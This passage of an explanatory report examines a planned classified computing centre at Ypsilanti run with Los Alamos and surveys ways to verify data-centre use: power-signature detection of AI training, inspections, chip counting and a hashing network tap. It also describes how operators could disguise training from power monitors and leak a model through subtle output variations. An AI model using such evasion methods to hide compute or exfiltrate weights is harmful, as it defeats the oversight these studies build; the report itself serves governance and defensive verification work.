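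The university's leaflets to residents gave a different impression. *University of Michigan Mailer Promises Its Data Center Isn’t Really a Data Center* (Gault, 2026) describes a postcard that promised research in medicine, clean energy, cybersecurity and engineering. A pamphlet said the centre would not make weapons and would help to "safely manage existing nuclear material out of state". These statements may all be true, but a resident who read only the leaflets would have had a poor idea of what most of the building was for.

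Several important facts are still missing:

- **The share of weapons work.** The federal building has about 83% of the floor space, close to the 85% that the University of Michigan's Ford School (2026) gives for Los Alamos researchers. But floor space is a poor guide to computing, and the laboratory also models wildfires and Arctic sea ice. Epperson found that the university and the laboratory referred most specific questions to each other.
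- **The computing capacity.** The university gives 50 megawatts at first and 100 later, and says it will settle the computing power during design. H100-equivalents would be a misleading unit here, because they measure 8-bit speed and weapons simulations have traditionally relied on 64-bit numbers.
- **The kind of weapons work.** Dylan Spaulding of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, distinguishes between maintaining old warheads and designing new ones. Ceccio called them "a continuum of activities".
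- **The money.** The university says that the laboratory will contribute $300 million under an agreement between them. But Giella (2026), in *Michigan community vows to fight back against billion dollar "data center"*, reports that the university's president told a member of Congress the laboratory had committed no funds. A laboratory spokesperson added that the classified centre was not in the nuclear agency's budget plans for later years.

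The university's board of regents approved $785 million in construction costs in November 2026, so the building is more certain than its main use. In a July letter, Grasso (2026), the university's president, and Thom Mason, the laboratory's director, said only that it was "reasonable to assume" such facilities contribute to nuclear security.

Backup generators would cover only 10% of the centre's load, which suggests that its work can be stopped and restarted, as some research can. This fits the university's statement that the centre will not support military operations in real time, but it would fit AI training equally well.

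The security plans show why fences are weak evidence of what a facility is used for. Grasso and Mason promised "an unobtrusive security perimeter", with badges, cameras and guards like those at other research campuses.

Most of this information is public because a state university needed a state grant, votes by its regents and some local goodwill. The university is exempt from local zoning, so the usual permits would have shown much less. Los Alamos is also expanding its computing on its own land in New Mexico, where it has fewer outsiders to persuade.

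### Telling training from other work by its power draw

Research published in 2026 suggests that a suitable power meter, if one could be installed, could distinguish AI training from other work. During training, thousands of chips calculate at high power, then pause to exchange results at lower power, repeating this cycle about once a second. Chips that answer customers' requests have no shared rhythm, because requests arrive at random and need different amounts of work.

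An ordinary utility meter that logs demand every 15 minutes would miss the cycle, but its readings can still give a weaker hint of training. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), training looks like a steady industrial load from hour to hour and can last for months. But an operator can also produce a steady load by keeping chips busy around the clock with other work.

The most detailed measurements come from Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They clamped a probe around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and took 10 million readings a second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. The method distinguished between training, serving customers (inference) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models that were not used to develop it.

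It would be hard to put such a probe on every chip in a large data centre, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies a single power meter for the whole facility, read at least twice a second. The rhythm in the power draw drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so the paper uses a sonar method for tracking a tone as its frequency changes. It also summarises a study by Rahman and Tajdari that used the chips' own sensors, which an operator might tamper with.

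| Study | Where the readings come from | Result with no attempt to hide | Result when the operator hides training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one chip's power cables | 97% accuracy | Resists many disguises, but not all |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Sensors on the chip, once a second | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% accuracy on the hardest cases |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated meter for a whole facility | At least 96% of training runs detected | At least 87% of runs detected over a day |

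The last figure is for the best of eight disguises, in which the operator greatly varied the amount of work in each cycle. This hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but in small-scale tests the operator needed 93–267% more computing to train an equally good model. A cheater might therefore need two to four times as many chips, which would be harder to buy and house unnoticed.

False alarms are manageable if inspectors wait for a full day of data before judging a site. At the 1% false-alarm rate that Kimpson and colleagues used for five-minute periods, an honest site would set off about three alarms a day. Their day-long test has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so inspectors who ran it daily at 100 honest sites would get about 36 false alarms a year and would need some way to resolve each one.

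The facility results are promising, but they come from simulated power data. In the simulation, one large job uses 90% of the computing equipment's peak power. A real operator might hide a smaller training run behind heavy customer traffic. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) lists recordings that include training hidden this way, though they come from H200 chips, not a whole data centre. Power swings can strain the grid, so operators also have an innocent reason to smooth them out.

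Even a perfect meter would only partly show what a facility is used for. It detects a repeating cycle, so other work with a similar cycle can cause a false positive. It also can't distinguish a company's chatbot from an intelligence agency's, because both run inference. At Ypsilanti, it might distinguish AI training from a physics simulation, but probably not a warhead simulation from a wildfire simulation.

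### Checking secrets without publishing them

An authority with legal powers could learn much more without telling the public. The simplest method is a confidential report to a regulator, similar in principle to the protected answers in the planned federal energy survey. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report to the Commerce Department the location and total computing power of any AI cluster above a threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 50,000 H100-equivalents. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A future rule could also require companies to report how much computing went to training, customers and government work.

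A regulator has to check such reports, because a company could leave out a building or misdescribe its use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, first gets the plans of a nuclear site from the government. Its inspectors then visit during and after construction to confirm that the site matches the plans.

Inspectors could check a data centre against plans showing every hall, power feed and network cable, and visit to confirm that there were no others. This would set a firm limit on what the site could do, and inspectors would not need to see any software. Early notice of construction matters because cables and pipes are easiest to check before the walls are closed. Nobody has set up a system like this for data centres.

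Inspectors could also count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately, since it needs only access and no new technology. They also suggest restricting the cables between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link would be enough to send text to customers, but too slow for efficient training across many groups.

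The most ambitious idea is to check records of the work itself. The operator would log what every chip did, and inspectors would re-run a sample of the jobs in a data centre that both sides trusted. If the results matched, the inspectors would subtract the verified chip-hours from the total available and see whether enough remained for a forbidden project.

A small gap in the records can leave enough computation unverified to break a limit on training. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors verified 95% of them, 360,000 would remain unverified. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, those hours could supply about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That exceeds the strictest proposed limit on training, 10²⁴ operations, but is only about a thousandth of the looser limit of 10²⁷.

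### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, groups verification options into six layers. The paper covers the use of thousands of chips for months at a time and treats satellite images as a supplement.

| Layer | How it would work | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected records of their own work | Basic features are common, but strong versions still have to be built |
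| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | Proposed, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Inspectors check that declared work accounts for the power used | Proposed, and needs trusted computers for the checking |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely | Ready to set up |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Needs little preparation |
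| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Already in use, but hard for others to verify |

Baker and colleagues argue that each layer, once finished, could verify an agreement by itself, so several would back one another up. They expect that a government could get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The three layers that depend on people are closer to ready, but a small, loyal staff could defeat them.

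The power studies have advanced the sensor layer since then. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that classifying work by power use would probably be difficult against a determined state. The new results are more encouraging, but the field is small. Baker and his co-author Gabriel Kulp each helped write one of the studies.

Researchers have also produced a detailed design for a network tap. The Oxford Martin School's 2025 report had proposed recording the traffic that crosses a data centre's boundary, and Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, work out how a device could do it:

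1. The device computes a "hash" of everything that enters or leaves. A hash is a short code that works like a fingerprint: it identifies the data but does not reveal them.
2. Inspectors receive only the hashes, while the operator keeps the original data.
3. Inspectors later choose some hashes, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility for checking.
4. The facility tells the inspectors whether the data match the declared work, without showing them the contents.

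Both sides can watch the device through optical splitters, so neither has to trust a processor that the other supplied. But the design checks only what leaves the building, so a secret job could still run inside. An operator might also smuggle information out by hiding it in tiny variations in a model's answers. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, a site with 200,000 GPUs could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days.

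So far they have a design and a software simulation. They estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device would need guards or other physical monitoring to ensure that no second cable or radio link left the site.

### Whether states would admit inspectors

The main objection to inspection is that no state would let foreigners into its classified data centres. An inspector might learn which agency uses a site, copy a valuable model or find a weakness to attack later. The nuclear precedent supports this objection. The United States and China, whose data centres would matter most, are among the five recognised nuclear-armed states, which can keep military sites out of IAEA inspections.

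States have nevertheless accepted inspections of very sensitive places. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia each allowed up to 18 inspections a year, including at bases with nuclear-armed missiles. The hosts could cover the warheads, so inspectors could count them without learning their design. The inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Rivals can therefore agree to such access, but it can end when relations worsen.

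Inspectors could make some checks outside the secret area. Ypsilanti's planned substation will supply only the computing centre, so inspectors could use a meter there to look for the pattern of power use typical of training without entering the building. The host might still object that second-by-second power readings reveal too much. A sealed meter that sent only an alarm would be easier to accept, provided both sides could examine how it worked.

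An agreement could also allow each country a limited amount of classified computing that nobody inspects. This exemption is harder to allow safely under a stricter training limit, because an exempt site that would need years to break a looser limit might break the strictest one in about a day.

Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, which would give honest governments a reason to allow inspections. Without such a rule, a refusal would prove very little, because a government with ordinary military secrets would refuse as readily as one that was cheating.

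Checks within one country are easier, because the inspectors can be citizens with security clearances. In the United States, congressional committees and inspectors general already examine classified programmes and sometimes publish summaries. Domestic checks would not reassure a foreign rival, which has no reason to trust the inspectors. But a cleared inspector could help the residents of Ypsilanti Township, for example by publishing only the share of computing time that went to weapons research.
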